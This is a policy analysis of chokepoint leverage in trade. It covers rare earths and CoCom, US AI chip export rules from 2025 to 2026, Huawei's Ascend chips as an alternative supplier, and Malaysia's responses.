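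### Rare earths

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets, catalysts and glass polishing. In 2010 China mined about 97% of the world's supply, well above Fishman's 90% mark. China cut its export quotas by about 40% that year. In September, after Japan arrested the captain of a Chinese trawler near disputed islands, shipments to Japan stopped for about two months. Beijing denied that it had ordered an embargo.

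By mid-2011, some rare earths cost more than ten times as much as they had in early 2010. Most of that increase had disappeared by the end of 2012. The political scientists Eugene Gholz and Llewelyn Hughes explain the episode by pointing to the structure of the market, in which many firms could adjust without waiting for their governments. Glass makers recycled their polishing powder, and magnet makers used less of the scarcest metals. Smugglers evaded the Chinese quotas, which Beijing struggled to enforce on its many small producers. Investors were already developing mines in Australia and California, and high prices sped up that work.

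The fall in prices then hurt the new suppliers. Molycorp, which had reopened the Californian mine, went bankrupt in 2015. The Australian company Lynas, which refines its ore in Malaysia, survived with the help of Japanese public finance and long-term Japanese customers. After losing a case at the World Trade Organization, China dropped its quotas in 2015, which made its supplies look safer and gave rivals even less reason to invest.

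China's share of mining has since fallen to about 70%. By the formula in the economic model, that would cut its power over a typical importer by about two-thirds. But China still refines about 90% of the world's rare earths. Its refiners operate on a large scale, have decades of experience separating the metals, and long faced weaker pollution rules than their competitors. For years, the Californian mine's new owner shipped its ore concentrate to China for processing. Buyers had diversified mining, which was easier to replace than refining, and China was able to use its hold on refining when it restricted rare earths again in 2025.

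### CoCom

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, is the closest precedent for the chip controls on China, because it aimed to hold back a rival's technology. The United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan agreed, without a treaty, on lists of goods with military uses that they would not sell to the Soviet bloc.

*Hard Then, Harder Now* finds that the committee worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its lists were short, but Washington later kept trying to lengthen them. A 1976 report for the Defense Department argued that knowing how to design and make a product mattered more than the product itself. The department then drew up a list of critical technologies covering fifteen broad fields, many with ordinary civilian uses. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States pressed its allies to tighten controls on personal computers,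 although shops worldwide sold them. Politicians had little to gain from defending a sale that might later embarrass them.

As the export control lists grew, exceptions also increased, reaching thousands a year in the 1970s. The United States requested exceptions for itself, and other members followed. One exception allowed an American firm to sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, and these machines probably helped improve Soviet missile guidance.

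Some companies broke the rules. Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold advanced milling machines that a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had earlier turned the Soviet buyers down, but agreed after learning that French firms were selling them similar equipment. Each breach made the next easier to justify, since a company that obeyed would lose the sale without keeping the technology from Moscow.

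The worst dispute concerned a gas pipeline from the Soviet Union to Western Europe. After Poland declared martial law in December 1981, the Reagan administration extended its sanctions to foreign companies supplying the project. European governments, including Margaret Thatcher's, told their firms to fulfil their contracts anyway. The administration lifted the sanctions in November 1982. US allies had defeated them by defying them, without needing any new technology.

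How much of the Western lead survived all this is uncertain. The US Defense Department calculated that Soviet theft and purchases had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. But in 1978 the official who directed its export controls had put the lead in electronics at only 2–5 years. The department also wanted stricter controls, which gave it a reason to stress the damage.

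*Hard Then, Harder Now* attributes more of the Soviet lag to central planning than to CoCom. Managers had quotas to meet and little reason to risk new methods. At one chemical plant, they made the British supplier rewrite its instructions to specify how many hands to use on a valve and how many turns to give it. The paper argues that China absorbs technology better than the Soviet Union did, so it could gain far more from the same leaks. The paper also predicts that allied discipline will be harder to maintain now. The Soviet bloc accounted for at most 10% of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

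The comparison is limited because several CoCom members could make good milling machines, so one lax government was enough to open a gap in the controls. A buyer that is denied ASML's best lithography machines has no other supplier to turn to.

### What makes erosion fast or slow

Leverage fell fastest where a capable competitor already existed and had little catching up to do. Alcatel needed a few years to replace American components in a product it knew well, whereas newcomers to rare earth refining had to learn a whole industrial process while competing with firms that had practised it for decades.

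A country's ability to escape a chokepoint also depends on how many others have to act. Russia could reorganise its own reserves within a year, but its financial messaging system still needed foreign banks to join. So one country can escape much of its exposure while the chokepoint remains almost as strong against everyone else.

Many alternatives fail once the emergency passes. Cheap Chinese rare earths returned to the market and bankrupted Molycorp, but Lynas had patient backers and survived. Subsidies and purchase contracts that outlast a shortage are therefore a better sign of lasting erosion in a state's leverage than projects governments announce at the height of the shortage. The same reasoning suggests that a state can slow this erosion by easing its restrictions before competitors grow large enough to be profitable.

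Allies can shift the balance of leverage faster than new factories can. In 2022 US allies helped stop Russia from using its euro reserves, and in 1982 their opposition made US sanctions on a Soviet gas pipeline unenforceable within months.

AI chips combine features of several of these cases. US leverage should erode first in chip design, because competing processors already exist and a country can adopt one on its own. It should erode much later in advanced lithography, where the know-how is at least as hard to copy as that for rare earth refining, unless the Dutch government stops cooperating.

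## US chip rules for the rest of the world, 2025–2026

Until 2025, the US did not limit how many Nvidia processors a company in Poland or Malaysia could buy. Its licensing rules covered China, some other adversaries and, from 2023, the Middle East and Central Asia, but not most other countries. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced that it would ration exports of these processors. The Trump administration dropped that plan before companies had to comply and tried to sell American AI as widely as possible. Then, in November 2026, it began requiring licences for exports to five countries where it saw a high risk that Chinese companies would get access to computing power.

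### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office. The rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended mainly on the buyer's country (BIS 2025).

| Group | Members | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt partners | Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan | No limit |
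| Middle group | Most other countries, including India, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil, Israel, Switzerland, Saudi Arabia and Poland | A national cap, with ways to exceed it |
| Countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and others | Refusal in nearly all cases |

Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts the middle group at about 120 countries. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were exempt partners, although all 27 belong to a single market. The exemption also depended on where a company had its headquarters, so a Polish firm could not have claimed it by building its data centre in Germany.

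BIS capped each country in the middle group at a cumulative 790 million units of "total processing performance" for 2025 to 2027, and would refuse further licences once a country reached the cap. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 processor scores about 15,800 (roughly 989 times 16), so the cap allowed around 50,000 of them, the figure in the White House (2025) summary. That is less than 2% of what Nvidia shipped in the last quarter of 2025, the equivalent of almost 3 million H100s.

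Countries could get more chips in several ways. A buyer could order up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and these did not count towards the cap. A government that aligned its export controls and technology security with American policy could double its cap to 100,000. An approved company could install up to 320,000 chips in one country by 2027, on top of the cap, but in the middle group this required an agreement between the host government and Washington. Approved cloud companies from the United States and the exempt partners could place up to 7% of their computing power in any one middle-group country, and up to 25% in total outside the exempt group.

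The last of these routes would probably have mattered most, because 7% of a very large company's computing power is many chips. A middle-group country could have hosted far more than 50,000 processors, as long as most of them belonged to firms like Microsoft or Amazon. That would have increased its dependence on American cloud services as well as American chips.

Approved companies also had to pass an annual outside audit against the US government's security standard for its most sensitive unclassified cloud data, and report their chip numbers twice a year. Companies with approval for a single country had to hand over customer lists and show that they could check whether chips had left that country, for example by timing signals to nearby servers. Every approved company had to end its dependence on advanced chips and networking equipment from China.

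This last condition penalised hedging, because a data centre operator that kept some Huawei processors in case the US cut off its supply risked losing its approval to obtain large numbers of American ones. In the economic model's terms, the rule provided generous access in return for a weaker outside option.

### The objections, and the reply

The European Commission objected to the rule the day it was published. Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and that all member states should be able to buy American chips without limits. Nvidia called the rule misguided. Oracle executive Ken Glueck had argued days earlier that it would hand most of the world's chip market to Chinese competitors. In February, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that customers in the middle group now doubted whether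 they could rely on American supply, and that China could gain from this as it had in 5G telecoms equipment.

All three companies stood to lose sales, so their forecasts deserve some suspicion. But CSIS, which does not sell chips, made the same argument when it warned of a slow drift away from American control.

Critics also expected excluded countries to turn to open models, whose weights anyone can download. The rule restricted the weights of the most advanced closed models but not those of open ones. A week after the rule was published, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that performed about as well as the best American reasoning model then on sale. A government worried about losing access to American models could now use a Chinese one, but it would still need processors to run it.

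Defenders of the rule answered that countries in the middle group had almost no other source of chips. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND, argued that China's chipmakers could not meet domestic demand, let alone export in large numbers. The White House said the overwhelming majority of orders were small enough to need no licence.

The rule's defenders and critics could both have been right, because they were largely talking about different years. A shortage of Chinese chips in 2025 is weak evidence of one in 2030, and the rule gave excluded buyers a reason to support a Chinese supplier in the meantime. The defenders' case depended on the United States using those years to build a lead that later competition could not undo.

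### Rescission after four months

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would rescind the AI diffusion rule and told its officials not to enforce it. BIS also promised a replacement, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

The Commerce Department's two main reasons were that the rule would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies with new requirements, and that it would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status. The second reason comes close to the theory of weaponized interdependence, but the department was describing diplomatic damage and did not say that any country had switched suppliers. On the same day, it warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the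 world could violate US export controls, so it was still trying to keep buyers away from the main alternative to US chips.

A second briefing, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), says the rescission came amid protests from industry and from US partners and allies. It is hard to tell how much the foreign protests mattered, because the new administration was discarding many of Biden's policies anyway and some of the largest American technology companies wanted this one rescinded.

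The episode can't show much about whether coercion drives countries to build alternatives, though it is often cited as an example of backlash. The caps never stopped a shipment, so no later national chip programme was a response to a shortage they caused. A programme could still have been a response to the fear of a shortage, since governments in the economic model diversify when they expect coercion. Showing this would require a government or company that changed a budget or supplier between January and May 2025, gave the rule as its reason, and kept the change after the rule ended. Four months is too short for most such decisions. The episode also can't show much about the defenders' claim that buyers had no alternative, because the caps never forced anyone to test it.

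Governments complained, mostly that they could not buy enough American chips. In the pipeline dispute of 1982, by contrast, European governments told their companies to ignore American sanctions. In 2025 the European Commission was asking for US permission to keep depending on American chips. Its protest suggests that the rule hurt American diplomacy, but also that demand for American chips was still very strong.

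### From rationing to selling

The Trump administration replaced the three groups with separate deals, beginning with large chip sales to the Gulf. These deals had little in common with a licensing system. In October 2025, for example, Malaysia agreed not to ban or limit exports of rare earths and other critical minerals to the United States, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). Malaysian firms also committed to buying about $150 billion of American semiconductors and aerospace and data centre equipment over five years.

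Malaysia's promise on minerals is a real concession because it limits the country's use of a possible chokepoint of its own. But the promise was part of a deal that lowered US tariffs on Malaysian goods, so Malaysia may have made it more for access to the American market than for access to chips.

In July 2025, President Trump also ordered a programme to export complete AI systems, which the Commerce Department launched on 21 October, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Groups of companies offer "full-stack" packages of chips, data centre equipment, data systems, models, security and applications. One stated aim is to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from American adversaries. Under the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia*, a designated package may receive priority in export licensing, help from American diplomats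 and referrals for financing.

This is much closer than the Diffusion Rule to the strategy that gives a state leverage in the economic model. A customer that buys the whole package depends on American suppliers at several layers and would have to replace all of them to become independent. The White House presents the programme differently. MeriTalk quotes Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, as saying that the United States wants to help countries build "meaningful AI sovereignty" and is not pursuing vendor lock-in. The same initiative would send up to 5,000 American volunteers and advisers abroad over five years. A customer may well gain control over its data and local applications, but it would still need US licences for its next shipment of processors.

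A third initiative concerned other suppliers. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a declaration in which governments promise to cooperate on secure supply chains for AI, from minerals to chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were early signatories, and India joined in February 2026. The declaration does not oblige signatories to join an American cut-off, but it is likely to help Washington organise the countries whose consent a cut-off would need.

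### The gaps left by the old rule

The promised replacement for the Diffusion Rule was slow to arrive. In March 2026 Reuters reported that officials were considering a worldwide scheme that might require buyers of 200,000 or more chips to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees. The Commerce Department withdrew its draft the same month, and no worldwide licence based on the buyer's country has replaced the Diffusion Rule since.

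NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* explains that when BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, it opened a way for Chinese companies to receive advanced chips at their sites outside China. Nobody knows how many they received over the following year. On 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) issued guidance that exporters still needed a licence for such sales. It argued that the requirement predated the Diffusion Rule and had never lapsed. Data centres could keep using the chips they already had.

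The guidance did not cover renting chips. A Chinese company can send its data and programs over the internet to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there and download the result. No chip enters China, and their owner need not be Chinese. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. If that is roughly right, the controls depended heavily on what happened in third countries.

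### Megaspeed and Jensen Huang's resignation

Megaspeed, a data centre company based in Singapore, became the best-known example of this trade. According to Grunewald's account, which draws on several newspaper investigations, it spent at least $4.6 billion on Nvidia servers to rent to Chinese customers such as Alibaba. The controls did not cover such rentals, but Megaspeed may also have smuggled some chips into China, which would be a crime. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department is leading the investigation and that Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025.

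Scripps News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid affair, national security concerns* (2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, admitted to an affair with a senior Megaspeed executive whom the US government suspects of spying for China. It also reports that Nvidia opened an investigation on 8 November 2026 and that Huang had resigned by the 12th. Megaspeed says the executive left in 2025 and no longer has any role there, according to Outlook India's *Megaspeed Says Alice Huang Left Firm In 2025* (2026).

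Huang had been one of the most influential opponents of tighter controls. Grunewald writes that for years Huang said there was no evidence of chip smuggling while lobbying to sell more to China. After Singapore detained the executive, Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the Commerce Department officials investigating Megaspeed to ask what was happening. The Justice Department later took over the case.

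A new rule followed on 15 November. BIS (2026) stated in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a Council on Foreign Relations fellow who had never seen a BIS rule written outside BIS. This may mean that the White House no longer trusted Commerce with the subject, which would be another setback for the already limited institutional capacity behind the controls.

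The scandal probably brought the rule forward and weakened those who would have fought it, rather than creating it. The rule amends ten parts of the export regulations, which is a lot to draft in a week, and Morrison Foerster says people in the industry had generally anticipated some of its changes.

### The rule of November 2026

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Its main provision requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide if the supplier knows that the centre will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H100s, far fewer than the tens of thousands of processors in a large training cluster. An operator cannot stay below the threshold by splitting a customer's work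 between linked sites, and the rule also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after its chips arrive. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media.

A second provision requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is, unless the buyer's ultimate parent is American. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia by filing reports, while a Malaysian competitor must apply for a licence. Like the Diffusion Rule, the provision favours American cloud companies in the countries it restricts. The rule also restores the older licence requirements for regions including the Middle East.

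The third provision affects countries that want to design their own processors. Chip manufacturers such as TSMC must presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise. They have fewer ways to show this when the designer comes from a country that needs a licence. US rules could therefore prevent TSMC from delivering an AI processor that a Brazilian firm designed itself.

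Washington also threatened governments directly. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says Commerce will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. Possible penalties include import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system. The document also formally removes the Diffusion Rule and confirms that the government never enforced it.

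Singapore was on the list of five even though it had signed Pax Silica as a trusted partner less than a year earlier.

### How the host countries reacted

Neither Malaysia nor Singapore responded defiantly. On 12 November, after the Megaspeed revelations but before the rule, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government was considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of high-performance chips (AsiaOne, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). On 18 November, Johari said operators should comply with the new restrictions (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026).

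Singapore's government said it was studying the details of new US rules on AI chip exports (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*). It also said in a statement that it does not condone companies using their links with Singapore to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*).

These concessions are useful. If Malaysia passes its monitoring law and shares the results, the US government will learn far more about where chips go than its small inspection staff could discover. Some of this cooperation may be voluntary, though. Singapore promotes itself as a place with reliable laws, so a smuggling scandal is bad for its business whatever the US does.

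Malaysia has a lot at stake in US chip rules. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, and Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, reports 123.5 billion ringgit of data centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026. Investors and lenders are now reassessing projects that rely on Chinese demand. More restrictions may follow. Wen (2026), in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*, reports that American lawmakers are trying to add export controls to the annual defence bill.

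The speed of these changes may do as much damage to American reliability as any one of them.

| Date | US action | Position of a Malaysian-owned data centre |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Publishes the Diffusion Rule | Expects a national cap of about 50,000 H100s |
| May 2025 | Drops the rule | Can buy without a licence |
| October 2025 | Signs a trade deal | Belongs to an industry that has promised large American purchases |
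| November 2026 | Issues the rule on rented computing power | Needs a licence for advanced chips |

BIS said in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* that publishing three years of caps would make the rules predictable, but the rules lasted four months. A Malaysian company planning a data centre that will run for a decade now has good reason to expect the terms to change again, whether they become stricter or looser.

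Two and a half weeks of official statements are not enough to tell what such companies will do. Data centres that already rent significant computing power to Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or risk losing future shipments. Those that fail to get one can look for other customers, or keep their Chinese customers and install Chinese processors.

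## China's chips as an alternative supplier, and the test in Malaysia

A country that loses access to American AI chips has one realistic foreign alternative, the Ascend processors designed by the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. Other Chinese companies design AI chips, but Huawei is the largest and has begun to compete for foreign governments' business. The more chips Huawei can sell abroad, and the better they work, the less Washington can demand of third countries.

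### What Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI chips provide about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia's in 2026, because Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips and each is much slower.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips, 2026 (estimate) | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power, 2026, in H100 equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
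| Chips compared below | Ascend 950DT | B300 |
| Peak speed, in quadrillions of 4-bit operations a second | 2 | 13.5 |
| Memory bandwidth, in terabytes a second | 4 | 8 |
| Assumed price | $20,000 | $40,000 |

At these prices, the B300 gives over three times as much computing speed per dollar, but the two chips give the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read stored data, often limits how fast a trained model generates text, because the chip has to read the model's weights repeatedly. The Ascend is therefore a better buy for running models than its speed suggests, though Nvidia's more mature software probably increases the B300's advantage in practice.

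Export controls keep ASML's best lithography machines out of China, so SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, prints its finest circuits in many passes on older machines. SMIC fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does, and Epoch AI expects that ratio to last through 2030.

For now, memory limits Huawei even more. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million Ascends in the 2026 estimate use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 use a slower kind that Chinese factories can supply. The other 510,000 depend on foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled, and the stockpile should run out in 2026.

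If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, it would produce only around 1 million H100 equivalents in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030 is 12 to 18 million. That would still leave Huawei far behind Nvidia, but it is more than half of what Nvidia will ship in 2026. Huawei could therefore become a serious alternative around 2030, because a third country looking for a fallback cares more about how many chips it can get than about which company leads.

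Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, gives an idea of present scale. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, measured its rooftop cooling equipment in satellite images to estimate how much power its computers can use, then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were probably installed. They estimate that it holds about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs, Huawei's best chip of 2025, and 8,000 older 910Bs. Together these equal about 81,000 H100s (90% confidence interval: 36,000 to 141,000), or 7% of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Even the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2.

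Horinger is one of the largest AI data centres in China, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts its cost so far at $6.4 billion. Much of the hardware probably contains foreign parts. A teardown of Huawei's 910C found a processor made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

### What Chinese AI companies use Ascends for

Chinese companies have had more success running finished models on Huawei's Ascend chips than training new ones. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascends, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. In April 2026 the South China Morning Post reported that Huawei had adapted its whole line of Ascend systems to run DeepSeek's V4 model, but that the most advanced Chinese models still relied on American chips for training.

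On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek released the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek said Ascend 950 chips already carried substantial customer traffic, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily (科技日报), reports that with inputs averaging 98,400 tokens (fragments of words), the system typically began to answer in 277 milliseconds and then produced 138 tokens a second.

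These are good speeds for a commercial service, but the system had already processed and stored 97.2% of the input, as happens in long conversations. A new document of the same length would take longer. The figures also don't show what share of DeepSeek's traffic runs on Ascends. SemiAnalysis had earlier found that DeepSeek still generated most of its output on Western hardware.

DeepSeek's code release may matter more to third countries than the speeds do. Programmers have spent years fitting their software to Nvidia's chips, but anyone can now start from code that works on Huawei's. In the economic model, that alone lowers American power. DeepSeek withheld some of the components for running a full service, including those that share stored results and spread work between machines, so a foreign operator would still have to build a lot.

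### How much of this the controls caused

Huawei was working on AI chips before Washington restricted them. It released CANN, the software for programming its Ascend AI chips, in 2018, a year before the United States put Huawei on its export blacklist. Beijing had set up its main national chip investment fund in 2014. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* finds that Chinese capacity to make older types of chips grew four times faster than world demand between 2014 and 2025, and now makes up about half the world total. The US controls mostly did not cover those chips, so they can hardly explain most of that growth.

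The controls probably led Chinese chipmakers' own customers to help them more. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* argues that the controls drew in Chinese companies and researchers who had been less committed to replacing American technology, and that investment in substitutes then sped up greatly. This makes sense, because a company that can buy Nvidia's best processors has little reason to spend months finding the faults in Huawei's software.

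The research firm TrendForce projected that Chinese designers would supply half of China's AI chip market in 2026, and Li's article, cited earlier, puts their share higher. These figures are weak evidence of how Ascends would sell abroad, because Nvidia cannot offer its best chips in China.

Hale (2026), in *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*, reaches a stronger conclusion, that Chinese companies benefited from the restrictions. Showing this would require an estimate of how those companies would have done without restrictions, and free trade might have helped them too. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that American sales before 2018 allowed China to develop some competitive capabilities. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* gives the example of Tesla, which helped build a Chinese electric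 car supply chain that now serves its competitors. It doesn't claim that export controls would have prevented this, but the example makes it hard to assume that China would have stayed dependent if American sales had continued.

There is better evidence that sales moved to other countries. In *The unintended effects of U.S. export controls on the semiconductor supply chain*, a European Commission study, Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) compared the dates of American measures with monthly trade data. American chip exports fell significantly, while exports of chipmaking tools from the EU, Japan and Singapore rose. The researchers interpret this as a sign that Washington's policy had limited force abroad. Some of the rise may have been temporary, with Chinese factories stocking up before other governments imposed their own controls.

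South Korean companies provide a small example of hedging that followed a specific American action. In 2025 Washington withdrew the standing permission that let Samsung and SK Hynix bring American tools into their factories in China, and replaced it with annual licences. By August 2026 both were testing tools from the Chinese company AMEC, according to an opinion article in Foreign Policy in Focus that cites the Japan Times. Neither had decided to use them on a large scale, but both were worried about spare parts, a concern that follows directly from the licensing change.

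The controls still seem to be limiting China's computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) calculates that 3 million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found restricted Nvidia processors still reaching China in September 2026, through universities and Southeast Asia among other routes. Few buyers would pay smugglers' higher prices if Ascend chips worked as well. But the controls also seem to be strengthening China's chip industry, which could make them less effective later.

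### What a foreign buyer can get

No foreign government is yet known to have chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones. Huawei's bid to build an AI data centre for the Egyptian government led Trump administration officials to work on a rival bid, according to *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a Bloomberg report.

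Supply limits how many chips Huawei can sell abroad. If it exported a twentieth of its 2026 output, all its foreign customers together would get about 44,000 H100 equivalents, less than the abandoned Diffusion Rule would have allowed a single middle-group country over three years. Huawei could export more only by taking more chips from Chinese companies that are already short of them. Fortune (2026) reports that DeepSeek was waiting for Huawei to make more Ascend 950s before cutting the price of its V4-Pro model.

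A buyer also has to consider American law. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned against using Huawei's Ascend chips, naming the 910B, 910C and 910D. It presumed that Huawei had designed or made them with American technology and therefore needed a licence, which it did not have, under the foreign direct product rule. The threat works much like secondary sanctions. A company with no American suppliers could perhaps ignore it, but most companies able to run a data centre have several.

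Servicing is another difficulty. If DeepSeek needed help from Huawei's engineers and still failed to train R2, a ministry in Cairo or Kuala Lumpur would probably need their help too, even though running existing models is easier. That would give Huawei, and potentially Beijing, influence over the system long after the sale.

### Malaysia's Huawei announcement and its withdrawal

On 19 May 2025, six days after the American warning, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, launched what she described as a national AI system running on Huawei chips. The country would deploy 3,000 units of Huawei's main AI product by 2026, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power* (2025). Developing Telecoms' *Malaysia ministry backtracks on use of Huawei GPUs in sovereign AI stack* describes a much smaller system at the launch, a cloud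 service run by a Malaysian company, Skyvast, that hosted a DeepSeek model on eight Ascend chips.

Fortune (2025) reports that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, cited the speech the next day as a reason for having dropped the Diffusion Rule. Teo's office withdrew her remarks about Huawei within a day of the speech and, according to Malay Mail (2025), gave no explanation. Huawei said it had sold no Ascends in Malaysia, which is hard to reconcile with the eight Teo mentioned unless they came through somebody else.

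On 21 May, Malaysia's trade ministry said that the project did not belong to the government and that the country complied with export control laws on chips, according to Developing Telecoms' *Malaysia's MITI says govt not involved in AI project*. The ministry also insisted on Malaysia's "sovereign right to formulate its policies", according to The Star's *Malaysian govt not involved in Skyvast-Huawei AI initiatives, Miti clarifies* (2025).

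Many people think Malaysia backed down under American pressure, and the timing is consistent with that. The events are also consistent with a deputy minister overselling a small private project and her colleagues correcting her. Nobody has shown that the government had ordered 3,000 units and then cancelled them.

### The permit rule and the trade agreement

Malaysia's next step is clearer evidence of American leverage. On 14 July 2025 it began requiring a permit, and at least 30 days' notice to the authorities, to export, transship or transit advanced AI chips of American origin. Ten days earlier, news outlets had reported that Washington was drafting restrictions on chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand. Malaysia's officials had their own reasons to dislike smuggling, but they plainly wrote the rule with Washington in mind, since it applies specifically to American chips.

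The permit rule applied to chips leaving Malaysia but did not stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia processors in Malaysian data centres. Such rentals were the larger gap until the American rule of November 2026. C4ADS's findings suggest that smuggling through the region also continued.

In the trade agreement of October 2025, Malaysia went beyond its promise on minerals and also agreed to align with American export controls and keep its companies from undermining them. On paper that is a very large concession, since Washington can change its controls whenever it likes. But as with the minerals, lower tariffs were part of what Malaysia got in return.

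### The decision still open in 2026

Less than a year later, Malaysia was considering Huawei again. Bloomberg's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026) reported on 7 September that the government was leaning towards Ascends for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) system meant to give it more control over national data. State-linked Telekom Malaysia manages the project, according to Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*. Malaysia was evaluating the 910C, which the American warning had named. *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* (Wang, 2026) noted the next day that Malaysia had not announced a supplier and that the number of chips was unclear.

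At Horinger's cost per unit of computing power, $494 million would pay for roughly 6,000 H100 equivalents, including buildings and power equipment. That is less than 1% of Huawei's 2026 output, so Huawei could certainly supply a state system for government data. But the budget is less than 2% of the data centre and cloud investment that Malaysia attracted in the first nine months of 2026, and Huawei could not replace Nvidia across the country.

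It is also unclear whether American coercion motivated the project. Its stated purpose is control over data, and the Ukrainian version of the Bloomberg report cites a person familiar with the discussions who says the government regards the choice as purely commercial. That may be true if Huawei offers a good price and Malaysia mainly wants to run existing models. But officials would have an incentive to say so even if it were not, because calling the project a hedge against Washington would invite retaliation.

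If Malaysia buys the 910C, the chip's reliance on Taiwanese and Korean parts will affect later orders more than machines already delivered, which nobody can recall. Once the stockpiles of those parts run out, Huawei will have to replace the 910C with chips that use Chinese parts, and Malaysia would have to wait for them alongside other buyers.

The November 2026 rule creates reasons both for and against buying from Huawei. Telekom Malaysia now needs a licence for advanced American chips, and Tanner reports in *Nvidia's manufacturing partners halt server shipments to SEA* that Nvidia told server makers including Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping its chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. That makes Huawei look like the more dependable supplier. But the rule also threatens governments that tolerate evasion, which makes this a bad time to provoke Washington by ordering a chip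 it has declared illegal.

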